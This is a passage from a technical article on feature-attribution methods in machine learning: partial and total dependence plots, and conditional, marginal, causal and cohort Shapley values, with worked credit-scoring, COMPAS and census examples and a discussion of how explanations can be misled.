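The second row is also the case's ICE curve. Loftus and colleagues prove that the two match for any model and dataset, because returning all the affected features to their original values leaves only the plotted feature changed. Partial dependence therefore always shows a natural direct effect on Ŷ, as they define it, even when the back-door criterion fails. They stress that the result does not necessarily apply to Y. It must also be possible to hold the other features fixed while the plotted one changes, and it isn't if the inputs are population, GDP and GDP per capita.

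The salary example shows that an effect on Ŷ can have the opposite sign from the effect on Y. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from these equations, its direct curve for P rose, although the true direct effect is negative. The forest's errors showed no trend against P or F, so an ordinary check would not have revealed the problem, but a total dependence plot of the errors did. P and F are so closely related in the data that a model can probably predict well even if it divides the effect between them wrongly.

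Zhao's account and the theorem use different definitions of "natural direct effect". Pearl's definition holds the mediator at the value it would have if the plotted feature stayed at its starting value. Suppose a model outputs an applicant's income if she has a degree and zero otherwise. Half the applicants have degrees, and the average income is 3 with a degree and 1 without. Partial dependence averages the change over everyone, so it rises by 2 when the degree input goes from 0 to 1. Pearl's effect holds incomes at what they would be without a degree, so it is 1, provided that degrees and income have no common cause. Zhao shows that another plot, accumulated local effects (ALE), matches Pearl's formula because it averages changes only over cases that start near the value in question. Averaging over everyone gives the same result when the change doesn't depend on the mediator, as in the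 salary model.

Direct effects also depend on which other features are in the list. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a model that classifies photographs of people. If "young" is the only feature in the list, its whole effect on the prediction counts as direct. If the list also includes grey hair and glasses, part of the effect is indirect, through those features. If the list covers every visible physical feature, the direct effect of "young" is zero. The total effect is the same in all three cases. The inputs chosen for the salary model matter in a similar way. A model trained on P alone would ideally predict 2P³ − P², and its partial dependence would rise by 1 between P = 0 and P = 1, instead of falling by 1.

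The choice between total and direct dependence can reverse a regulator's or scientist's conclusion. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells and plotted the predicted level of one protein, p44/42, against another, PKA. Total dependence, calculated using a causal graph from the biological literature, increased with PKA, but partial dependence, ALE and SHAP all showed a decrease.

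The total curve can be misleading if the causal graph behind it is wrong. In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, a predictive model with the correct form still produced misleading curves when one arrow in the graph pointed the wrong way. In data on breast tumours, a causal discovery algorithm could not determine the direction of the arrow between cell size and cell shape. When the researchers drew the plots with the arrow in each direction and with no arrow, the apparent influence of cell shape on the predicted diagnosis changed. Plotting the range of curves from several plausible graphs at least makes such disagreement visible.

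It isn't always possible to tell from the data alone that a causal graph is needed. Zhao gives an example with two independent features, X₁ and X₂, which are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model's output is X₂. If neither feature affects the other, changing X₁ doesn't change the output. But if X₂ is the product of X₁ and an unrecorded random sign, flipping X₁ flips the output in every case, even though the data on X₁ and X₂ look the same. The ICE curves for X₁ are flat under both assumptions. Under the second, the individual total dependence curves slope up for half the cases and down for the rest.

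With a causal model, one can also plot the output against a feature that the predictive model never receives. Loftus, Bynum and colleagues point out in *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations* that partial dependence on such a feature is always zero. Total dependence can be nonzero because the feature can affect the model's inputs. For example, an auditor could plot a credit score against parental wealth, given equations for how wealth affects education and income. Plotting a bird classifier's output against wing shape would require equations for how wing shape changes the pixels.

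## Removing features by conditioning on those that are kept

Conditional removal treats a dropped feature as unknown and uses the remaining features to predict it. The value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where X_S stands for the features in S and x_S for their values in the case at hand. It is the average output over all cases that share those values.

In the credit-scoring example, the score is f = 10·X₂, and education X₁ and income X₂ have a correlation of 0.8. The applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5. The average score is 0, so v(∅) = 0. If average income rises linearly with education, people with her education have an average income of 0.8, which gives v({1}) = 8. Her income alone determines the score, so v({2}) and v({1, 2}) are both 15.

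| Order | Contribution of education | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| education, then income | 8 − 0 = 8 | 15 − 8 = 7 |
| income, then education | 15 − 15 = 0 | 15 − 0 = 15 |
| average | 4 | 11 |

Education gets 4 of the 15 points, although the formula ignores it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for linear models with two standardised features. If the coefficients are β₁ and β₂ and the correlation is ρ, the first feature gets

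φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The first term is the feature's contribution through its own coefficient, and the second shifts credit between the correlated features. Here β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 10, so φ₁ = 0.4 · 10 = 4. An applicant with the same income but an education of −1 would also score 15, but education would get −4 and income 19.

### Estimating the conditional expectation

The calculation above was easy because it involved one known correlation. With d features, an analyst needs a conditional distribution for almost all of the 2ᵈ subsets, and if the features are continuous, the data may contain no other case that matches the kept values exactly.

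Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, estimate v(S) by simulation. They fill in the removed features with values that are plausible given the kept ones, run the model on each completed case and average the outputs. Their simplest way of finding plausible values assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. Given the kept features S, the removed features R then also have a normal distribution, with

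mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

For the applicant's income given her education, the mean is 0 + 0.8 · (1 − 0) = 0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The method needs only the means and covariances of the training data, but it can be inaccurate if the features are skewed or fall into separate clusters. The Gaussian copula variant transforms each feature to have a normal distribution, applies the formula and converts the results back. This handles skewed features but still assumes that the dependence between them is Gaussian. Neither version can work with categories, such as the district of a flat, unless the analyst first turns them into numbers.

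Their kernel method doesn't assume a particular distribution. It gives each training case a weight that depends on how close its kept features are to those of the case at hand:

w = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

D is a distance that accounts for the scales and correlations of the kept features, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To estimate v(S), the analyst combines the applicant's kept values with each training case's removed values, runs the model on each combination and takes the weighted average of the outputs. With σ = 0.1, a training case with an education of 1.1 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with an education of 1.3 gets 0.01. A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate depend on a few cases, while a very wide one weights all cases equally, which amounts to marginal removal.

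The kernel method becomes less reliable as the number of kept features grows, because few training cases are close to the applicant on all of them. Aas and colleagues found that it worked well with up to about three kept features but the Gaussian methods did better with more, so they combined the two. In a simulation with ten skewed features, the average error of the attributions was 1.18 with marginal removal, 0.38 with the Gaussian method, 0.31 with the kernel method and 0.20 with the combination.

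*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) uses neural networks to handle more complex data, such as images. The "data manifold" is the part of the input space that real data occupy. The paper's first method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few hidden numbers and reconstructs the case from them. Another network learns to infer the hidden numbers from an incomplete case, so that the autoencoder can fill in the rest. The method assumes that the features are independent once the hidden numbers are known. A single autoencoder works for every subset of features and for any model of the same data.

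In the second method, Frye and colleagues train a surrogate network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs, without filling in the missing features. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction of f(X) from X_S that has the smallest mean squared error. The surrogate was more accurate than the autoencoder on all four of their datasets and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model. On images of handwritten digits, the surrogate's squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the autoencoder and 0.045 for marginal removal. However, each new model needs its own surrogate. Analysts can also fit a separate regression for every subset, which is simpler but means fitting more than 16,000 regressions for 14 features.

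### Comparisons of the estimators

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) tested these approaches on simulated data with eight features and on four real datasets. Methods that assumed the correct distribution were usually the most accurate. When the simulated features were skewed and heavy-tailed, the Gaussian method did worse, and a method that assumed the right distribution was generally best, followed by an autoencoder. Marginal removal was accurate when the features were nearly independent, but was often the worst method when they were highly correlated.

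Separate regressions tended to do best when they had the same form as the model. For example, with a random forest model of red wine data, separate random forests had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.118 for the Gaussian method and 0.145 for marginal removal. Regressions can also be faster. In one simulation, the Gaussian method needed almost 16 million model runs and 37 minutes of computing time to explain 250 predictions. A flexible regression took under two minutes, nearly all of it for training.

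Costs rise steeply with more features. Olsen and colleagues trained some of their surrogates on every combination of a training case and a subset. A thousand cases with eight features produce 254,000 rows of training data, but with sixteen features they produce 65.5 million. On US census data with 14 features and 30,000 training cases, these surrogates ran out of memory. Other methods finished, with these results:

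| Estimator | Error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0.041 | 1.2 hours |
| Separate additive regressions | 0.033 | 2.6 hours |
| Autoencoder | 0.027 | 5.5 days |
| Separate boosted trees | 0.026 | 35 days |
| Separate random forests | 0.027 | 99 days |
| Surrogate network based on Frye and colleagues | 0.085 | 3.7 days |

The error is the squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of v(S), averaged over cases and subsets. It can rank the estimators even when the true v(S) is unknown, but it doesn't show how close even the best estimate is to it. The surrogate network had about twice the error of marginal removal. Frye and colleagues, using data from the same census, found their surrogate more accurate than marginal removal (0.025 against 0.034). The two teams explained different models and trained their surrogates differently, so a good result for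 a neural surrogate in one study may not carry over to another.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests TabPFN, a newer regression method that uses a network pre-trained on synthetic tables. Running a separate TabPFN regression for each subset of features often outperformed earlier estimators, particularly when the predictive model was smooth. Using TabPFN as a single surrogate for all subsets worked less well, probably because the synthetic tables rarely had whole columns missing.

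Estimates also vary from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the conditional estimation five times for each of 79 cases in a diabetes dataset, changing only the random seed. The top-ranked feature changed in 10% of cases for one model and 13% for another, less often than with marginal estimation. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python with a wide range of conditional estimators, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), neither it nor a similar package provides confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importances. That paper develops such intervals for a feature's importance across a population.

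These comparisons can't show whether conditional removal is the right rule. Aas and colleagues measured an attribution's error against the exact conditional Shapley value, so marginal removal was bound to do badly when features were correlated. Janzing and colleagues instead used the marginal Shapley value as the truth in tests on linear models, and conditional removal did badly.

### A feature that the model never uses

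The argument of Janzing and colleagues against conditional removal relies on their model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, whose two binary inputs always agree. For a case in which both inputs are 1, the two removal rules give these values:

| Features kept | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional removal, X₂ contributes 1/2 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1/4, the same as for X₁. Under marginal removal, X₂ never contributes anything, so X₁ gets the whole 1/2.

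This is consistent with the null player axiom, which gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. The axiom applies to v, and X₂ changes v by raising the expected output from 1/2 to 1 when no other feature is present. The conditional v is symmetric in the two features, so the symmetry axiom requires them to get equal shares. Janzing and colleagues accept that the null player axiom holds for v, but argue that users care about whether f depends on the feature.

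Conditional attributions also depend on how many features carry the same information. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* demonstrates this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the lender's data contain a second, identical education column, and the score still depends only on income. Each column now gets 2.67 points, so education's total rises from 4 to 5.33 and income's falls from 11 to 9.67. Two fairness audits of the same scoring formula could thus report different figures for a sensitive feature because one included a duplicate.

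### The case for crediting indirect influence

Defenders of conditional removal consider it an advantage that a feature can get credit even if the model does not use it. Through redlining, American lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, which excluded many Black applicants even when a decision did not mention race. A model that ignores race but relies on postcodes could do the same. Marginal removal would give race no credit, which might wrongly reassure an auditor, whereas conditional removal would credit race for helping to predict the postcode. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses conditional values, cites the view that they measure a model's dependence on the information in a feature, rather than its algebraic dependence on the feature itself.

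Frye and colleagues add that a model's algebraic dependence on its inputs can be arbitrary. In the example with two identical inputs, the functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 return the same output in every case that occurs. When both inputs are 1, X₂'s marginal Shapley value is 0 for the first function, 1/2 for the second and 1/4 for the third. Its conditional value is 1/4 for all three. If X₂ were a sensitive feature, a developer could reduce its marginal value to zero by choosing the first function, without changing any of the model's decisions.

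To test this on real data, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the person's recorded sex was switched. The new network was as accurate as the original and agreed with it on 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar to the original network's. The data also record whether a person is a husband or a wife, so a network can still infer sex from the other inputs.

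The experiment shows that sex can be linked to the predictions even when its marginal value is zero. But a conditional value above zero doesn't prove discrimination. If men and women in the data worked different hours, sex would have a conditional value above zero even in a model that used only working hours. An auditor would still have to find out which inputs produced the association and judge whether using them was acceptable. It is also unclear how much conditional values help people in practice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that they made human reviewers significantly more confident but no more accurate.

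Conditional values are also defended as a way to learn about the real outcome. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, v(S) is the probability of the outcome given only the features in S, so conditional values show how much each feature helps to predict that outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these drugs and calculated the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug. These averages agreed with the conditional values, which were computed from the original forest without retraining.

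### Association has no direction

The main causal objection to conditional values is that they depend only on the model and the joint distribution of its inputs, which don't determine what causes what. Education gets 4 points and income 11 whether education raises income, higher incomes pay for more education, or rich parents help with both. So the applicant can't use the 4 points to decide whether to get another degree.

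Rozenfeld shows how conditional values combine opposite causal assumptions. He compares them with attributions that count only the order in which the cause comes before its effect:

| Assumption | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|
| education causes income | 8 | 7 |
| income causes education | 0 | 15 |
| average of the two | 4 | 11 |

The average equals the conditional Shapley values. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other, and that analysts should not use it for correlated features. He prefers marginal removal, which leaves out effects between features.

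The averages match because a Shapley value is an average over orders, and with two features each order corresponds to one causal direction. This is a good reason not to read the 4 points as the effect of education. The weaker claim that education carries information about the score can still hold, and it may be all an auditor needs when checking whether scores track race. With more features, even the sign of a conditional value can mislead someone who reads it causally, as when conditioning on glucose made a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes.

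## Removing features by setting the model's inputs

Marginal removal fills in the dropped inputs without regard to the kept ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that this is right even for correlated features, if the question is what the model outputs when someone sets its inputs.

### From true features to inputs

Their argument separates two things that usually have the same value. An applicant's true income is a fact about her life, while the income input is a number in the lender's program. Normally the program receives the true value, but a clerk could type in something else. The argument has four steps:

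1. Each true feature causes the corresponding input, and the inputs cause the output. The true features can't affect the output in any other way.
2. The intervention do(X_S = x_S) sets the inputs in S by hand. It cuts the arrows that lead from the true features to these inputs and changes nothing else.
3. The remaining inputs, X_R, still copy their true features, which the intervention has not touched. They therefore keep the joint distribution they have in the data, including the correlations among themselves.
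4. The expected output is the average of f over that distribution:

E[Ŷ | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the value function of marginal removal. Conditional removal would instead average over people who really have the values x_S. Learning that an applicant has an education of 1 gives us evidence about her income that we don't get by typing a 1 into the education field.

In the credit-scoring example, the score is f = 10·X₂, and the applicant has an education of 1 and an income of 1.5. If the analyst sets only education, incomes keep their overall average of 0, so v({1}) = 0, compared with 8 under conditional removal. Both rules give v(∅) = 0 and v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 15.

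| Order | Contribution of education | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| education, then income | 0 − 0 = 0 | 15 − 0 = 15 |
| income, then education | 15 − 15 = 0 | 15 − 0 = 15 |
| average | 0 | 15 |

Education gets nothing and income gets all 15 points. To estimate such values for a more complicated model, an analyst takes a sample of past applicants, replaces their inputs in S with this applicant's, runs the model on every altered record and averages the outputs. This takes much less computation than estimating conditional distributions.

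The third step implies that the dropped inputs should all come from the same record. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reports that some methods, including Quantitative Input Influence, draw each one separately. This also breaks the correlations among the dropped inputs, which an intervention on S would leave intact. Analysts in the *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* study still rated explanations of this kind the clearest.

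### Why the derivation needs no graph of the features

Education and income are correlated because of causal relationships between the true features, whatever those relationships are. Overwriting an input doesn't change the person's true features, so it doesn't change the other inputs, which are copied from them. The attributions are therefore 0 and 15 in every case. The only causal knowledge required is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

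This result depends on three conditions:

- The features to be explained are the model's own inputs. A macro-level feature such as wing shape fails this condition because the program has no field for it.
- Each input can be set without changing the others.
- The question is about f, rather than about the real outcome or what would happen if a feature changed in the world.

The second condition can fail in ordinary tables. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers a model with inputs X₁, X₂ and an engineered feature X₃ = X₁X₂. If the program calculates the product itself, nobody can set X₃ separately, and an analyst should explain the output in terms of X₁ and X₂. If X₃ is a separate column, an analyst can overwrite it, but X₃ will then usually no longer equal X₁X₂.

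The causal interpretation is now common. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes the marginal value function with the do-operator. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use marginal removal by default. The software can't check whether the three conditions hold, and it produces attributions even when they don't.

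### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two removal rules numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α₀ + Σ αⱼxⱼ, and took the true attribution of feature j to be αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), its coefficient times its deviation from the mean. They computed marginal values with the SHAP package and conditional values with the R package shapr.

The first experiments used simulated Gaussian data with three or ten features. Each run had new random coefficients and correlations, but one of the three features, or three of the ten, always had a coefficient of zero. The researchers did 1,000 runs with samples of 1,000 cases. The marginal values were closer to the chosen truth, and the most precise ones came mainly from features with a coefficient of zero.

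The other experiment used 10,299 smartphone records of people's activities. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four of the 561 features at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained its output for a random record. They estimated the conditional expectations with the kernel method of Aas and colleagues. The marginal values again had smaller errors.

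These experiments define the "true" attribution as the marginal Shapley value, so they illustrate the argument for marginal removal but do not test it. Errors in the marginal estimates come only from limited samples and inexact calculation, while even a perfect estimate of the conditional values would be scored as wrong when features are correlated.

The linear formula also helps answer Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi's objection about symmetry. Suppose that f adds two independent inputs, each worth 1 or 2, and that both equal 2 in the case being explained. If the first input equals 2 in 90% of cases and the second in only 10%, their means are 1.9 and 1.1, so they get attributions of 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the attributions differ even though f treats the two inputs alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the attributions explain why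 the output differs from its average, and the more unusual value contributes more to that difference. Conditional removal gives the same result because the inputs are independent.

### Inputs that never occur

Mixing one person's values with another's can produce people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that marginal removal may combine "never married" with "husband" in census data. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) mentions people who graduated from high school before they were born, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. A model has learned nothing about such cases, but its outputs for them still affect the attributions.

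Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, shows how large the effect can be. In a version of his example with simple numbers, X₁ is a bank balance, standardised and normally distributed, and X₂ is a flag that equals 1 if the balance is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is X₁ for negative balances and 2X₁ for positive ones. At least three models can produce these outputs:

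- The formula X₁ + X₁X₂.
- A decision tree that splits first on the flag. The branch for flag 1 has only seen positive balances, so it treats a negative balance like the lowest one it knows and returns about 0.
- A decision tree that uses only the balance.

The three models give the same output for every customer who could exist. For a customer with a balance of −2 and a flag of 0, each returns −2. The average output is 0.40, so the attributions divide a difference of −2.40 among the features. To find v({1}), marginal removal fixes the balance at −2 and draws the flag from the data, where it is 1 for half of the customers. A balance of −2 with a flag of 1 is impossible, and the three models give different outputs for it.

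| Model | Output for balance −2, flag 1 | v({1}) | Attribution of balance | Attribution of flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −4 | −3 | −2.70 | 0.30 |
| Tree that splits first on the flag | 0 | −1 | −1.50 | −0.90 |
| Tree that uses only the balance | −2 | −2 | −2.40 | 0 |

The flag's attribution can be positive, negative or zero. Rozenfeld notes that small random differences in the training data could lead to one tree instead of the other. Conditional removal gives the balance −1.80 and the flag −0.60 for all three models, because it evaluates the models only on combinations of feature values that occur.

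A defender of marginal removal can reply that the three programs would return different scores if a faulty database set the flag to 1, and that an engineer might want to know this. But a customer who asks about her own score has little use for an explanation that depends on impossible customers. In his earlier paper, Rozenfeld argues that extrapolation is a practical problem caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, not a flaw in the principle of marginal removal. More data can help when a combination is rare, but a negative balance with a positive flag is impossible, so that case requires a change in the method.

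### Models built to mislead an explanation

A developer can also exploit the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on a protected feature in real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) notes that race can receive no credit in this way even if it alone determines the decisions about real people.

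The original experiment used data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated it and found that some combinations of SHAP and LIME detected the bias substantially better than either method alone. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) made discriminatory models look neutral in these plots while leaving almost all their predictions unchanged. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer therefore can't rely on marginal values or partial dependence alone.

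### Restricting the calculation to realistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which sets the inputs in the same way but ignores combinations outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

Z might be the set of points where the estimated data density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that holds 99% of the data. In practice, the analyst creates the mixed records as before, uses a classifier to judge which are realistic, and averages the model's outputs for those. The model's behaviour outside Z then has no effect on the attributions.

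In one experiment, two features had a correlation of 0.85 and the model used only X₁. ManifoldShap wrongly gave X₂ the larger attribution in 4% of 500 cases, compared with more than 30% for conditional values and none for unrestricted interventional values. A modified version of the model also depended on X₂, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. For this version, the error rate rose to more than 50% for unrestricted interventional values and about 10% for ManifoldShap.

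Another test used a model that classified real COMPAS defendants by race alone, but used two irrelevant columns correlated with race for unrealistic inputs. Both marginal and conditional values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. However, the model changed its behaviour at the boundary of Z, the same region that ManifoldShap used. A real auditor would not know where a dishonest developer had drawn that boundary, and ManifoldShap does not protect against changes inside Z.

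The restriction also weakens the causal interpretation. In the earlier example of two binary inputs that always agree, where the model uses only X₁, setting X₂ to 1 gives X₁ = 0 in half of the mixed records. ManifoldShap discards those records because that combination never occurs, so v({2}) = 1. The unused X₂ then gets an attribution of 1/4, the same as under conditional removal. ManifoldShap also gives exactly the conditional values in the bank-balance example if Z contains only the possible combinations.

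An unused feature is guaranteed an attribution of zero only if its value never affects whether a combination falls inside Z. According to Taufiq and colleagues, a larger region brings the attributions closer to ordinary interventional ones but lets in more unrealistic inputs. Finding the region can also be difficult. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that this fix requires an estimate of the data's density, which is harder to learn than the classifier being explained.

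Rozenfeld's own fix is to compare each case only with similar ones. He tested it on about 680,000 French car insurance policies, explaining 3,150 predictions of claim frequency by comparing each driver only with others of the same age. Young drivers rarely have the best "bonus-malus" rating, which takes years of driving to earn, so this avoids combining an 18-year-old's age with an experienced driver's rating.

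However, the average prediction now differs by age, and that difference must be attributed to one of the features. Rozenfeld attributes it to age, because age influences the rating rather than the reverse. Among drivers with ratings near 50, the best possible rating, the standard attributions for the rating did not vary with age, but the new ones did. Neither set could be checked against known correct values. The method avoids most impossible inputs, but it requires causal knowledge that marginal removal did not need, and it no longer satisfies the symmetry axiom.

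### Using only observed cases

Mase and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably tell possible inputs from impossible ones using a sample. Their method, cohort Shapley, creates no artificial records. The analyst first defines what counts as similar for each feature, such as ages within the same band. v(S) is the average output over all observed cases that are similar to the target on every feature in S.

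They illustrate it with three binary features and the model f = x₁ − 2x₂, which ignores x₃. Seven of the eight combinations occur once each, and (1, 1, 0) is impossible. The target is (0, 0, 0), for which the output is 0. The average output over the seven cases is −3/7, or about −0.43. Three cases share the target's value of x₃, with outputs of 0, −2 and 1, so v({3}) = −1/3. Knowing x₃ has changed the average, and the feature gets a little credit:

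| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | −0.55 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Marginal Shapley | −0.43 | 0.86 | 0 |

Cohort Shapley is therefore a form of conditional removal, so it can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Mase and colleagues want this property for fairness audits. They applied the method to 5,278 Black and White defendants scored by COMPAS, which does not use race as an input. Race's attribution for predicted risk was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one. This shows an association, which could arise through other inputs such as criminal history. Mase and colleagues consider the data probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

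The method needs only the recorded outputs, so it works for a proprietary model that an auditor can't run. It can also explain a model's errors. Black defendants reoffended less than predicted, and White defendants more. Knowing that a defendant was Black lowered actual minus predicted reoffending by 3.6 percentage points on average, while knowing that a defendant was White raised it by 5.4 points.

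Cohort Shapley's results depend on how the analyst defines similarity, which is hard to do for continuous features. Mase and colleagues prefer this explicit choice to a second black-box model that fills in missing values. The cohorts also shrink as the number of kept features grows, and the computation for exact values grows exponentially with the total number of features. Because cohort Shapley never sets an input, it can't show what the program would do if somebody changed one.

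### Effects that run through other features

Even with realistic inputs, marginal removal leaves out part of what people may mean by a feature's influence. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) divides the change in v from adding a feature into two parts. The direct part is the change in the expected output when the feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the dropped features stays the same. The indirect part comes from any change that setting the feature causes in that distribution. Marginal removal never changes the distribution, so the indirect part is always zero.

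Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. If an autumn day and a winter day are both 13°C, marginal values explain the two predictions identically, although 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Marginal values also give no credit to a root cause that works entirely through other features, as a genetic marker might. Heskes and colleagues consider this very different from how people usually assign causes. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also objects to drawing X₂ at random in a model where X₁ partly determines X₂, because doing so contradicts the known relation between them.

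Janzing and colleagues leave out these effects deliberately, because they are asking about the program, not the world outside it. Both groups use the do-operator, but Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features themselves, without separating true features from inputs. The attribution of 0 for education therefore answers the clerk's question, but not necessarily the question of an applicant considering another degree.

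Sometimes the two questions have the same answer. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that marginal removal also corresponds to an intervention in the world if the features do not depend on one another. For the effect of a single feature, this holds as long as that feature doesn't influence the others. So the attribution of 0 is also right for the applicant if another degree would not change her income.

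## Using a causal graph of the features

An applicant who is considering another degree needs a value function that accounts for the effect of her education on her income. This requires a causal graph of the features themselves, and researchers have proposed several ways to divide credit given such a graph.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues define the value function as the expected output after an intervention on the real features:

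v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here the interventions change facts about the applicant, not entries in a program, so the dropped features respond if arrows lead to them from S. To calculate v(S), the analyst goes through the dropped features in causal order and draws each one from its distribution given its direct causes. Causes in S keep the values the analyst has set, and the other causes have the values just drawn. With R for the dropped features and pa(j) for the direct causes of feature j, the distribution is

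P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π_{j ∈ R} P(X_j | X_pa(j))

This version assumes that the features have no hidden common causes. If they do, the graph determines whether v(S) can be calculated from data alone.

In the credit-scoring example, the score is f = 10·X₂, education X₁ and income X₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and the applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5. Setting her income to 1.5 gives a score of 15 under any causal graph, but the effect of setting her education to 1 depends on the graph.

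| Causal assumption | v({education}) | v({income}) | Education gets | Income gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education causes income | 8 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Income causes education | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| A hidden common cause links them | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

If education causes income, setting education to 1 raises average income to 0.8 and the average score to 8. Under the other two assumptions, income does not change.

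The first row also shows how an attribution splits into direct and indirect parts. When education comes before income, changing education while income keeps its old distribution leaves the average score at 0, so the direct part is 0. Letting income respond then raises the score by 8, which is the indirect part. When income comes first, education adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives education 0 direct and 4 indirect points, while all of income's 11 points are direct.

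Conditional removal also gives 4 and 11, but only because this formula doesn't use education. Suppose a second lender uses 5·X₁ + 10·X₂, which gives the applicant 20 points. If education causes income, setting her income to 1.5 tells us nothing about her education, so v({income}) = 15. Observing an income of 1.5 suggests an above-average education, so conditional removal gives v({income}) = 15 + 5 · 1.2 = 21. The causal Shapley values are 9 for education and 11 for income, and the conditional ones are 6 and 14.

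A feature's causal Shapley value can differ from the effect of changing that feature. Under the first lender's formula, moving education from the average to 1 raises the expected score by 8 points, but education's causal Shapley value is only 4 because half of the orders set income first. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) explains that the downstream feature keeps some credit for the same reason, since some orders set it while its cause is still free to vary. An applicant who wants to know how another degree would change her score should therefore use the 8-point effect or a total dependence plot.

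Analysts rarely know the whole graph, so Heskes and colleagues let them group the features and specify a causal order only for the groups. Within each group, the analyst states whether the features share a hidden common cause or influence one another, as obesity and sleep apnoea may. Setting one feature leaves the rest of its group unchanged if they share a hidden common cause, but if they influence one another, the others respond as they would to an observed value. If all the features are in one group, the causal values equal the marginal ones under a hidden common cause and the conditional ones under mutual influence. Anyone who reads marginal or conditional values as effects in the world therefore implicitly assumes one of these two structures.

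Heskes and colleagues tested the method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained a boosted-tree model on a time trend, the season and the weather, and specified that season influences weather. They then compared an October day and a December day, both at about 13°C. Unlike the marginal values, the causal values credited season as well as temperature and differed between the two days.

There was no correct answer to compare these attributions with. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of Heskes and colleagues' paper, some reviewers found the experiments very sketchy. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* lists later applications in health research, including a study of Covid-19 and socioeconomic disparities in the United States that used three plausible partial graphs.

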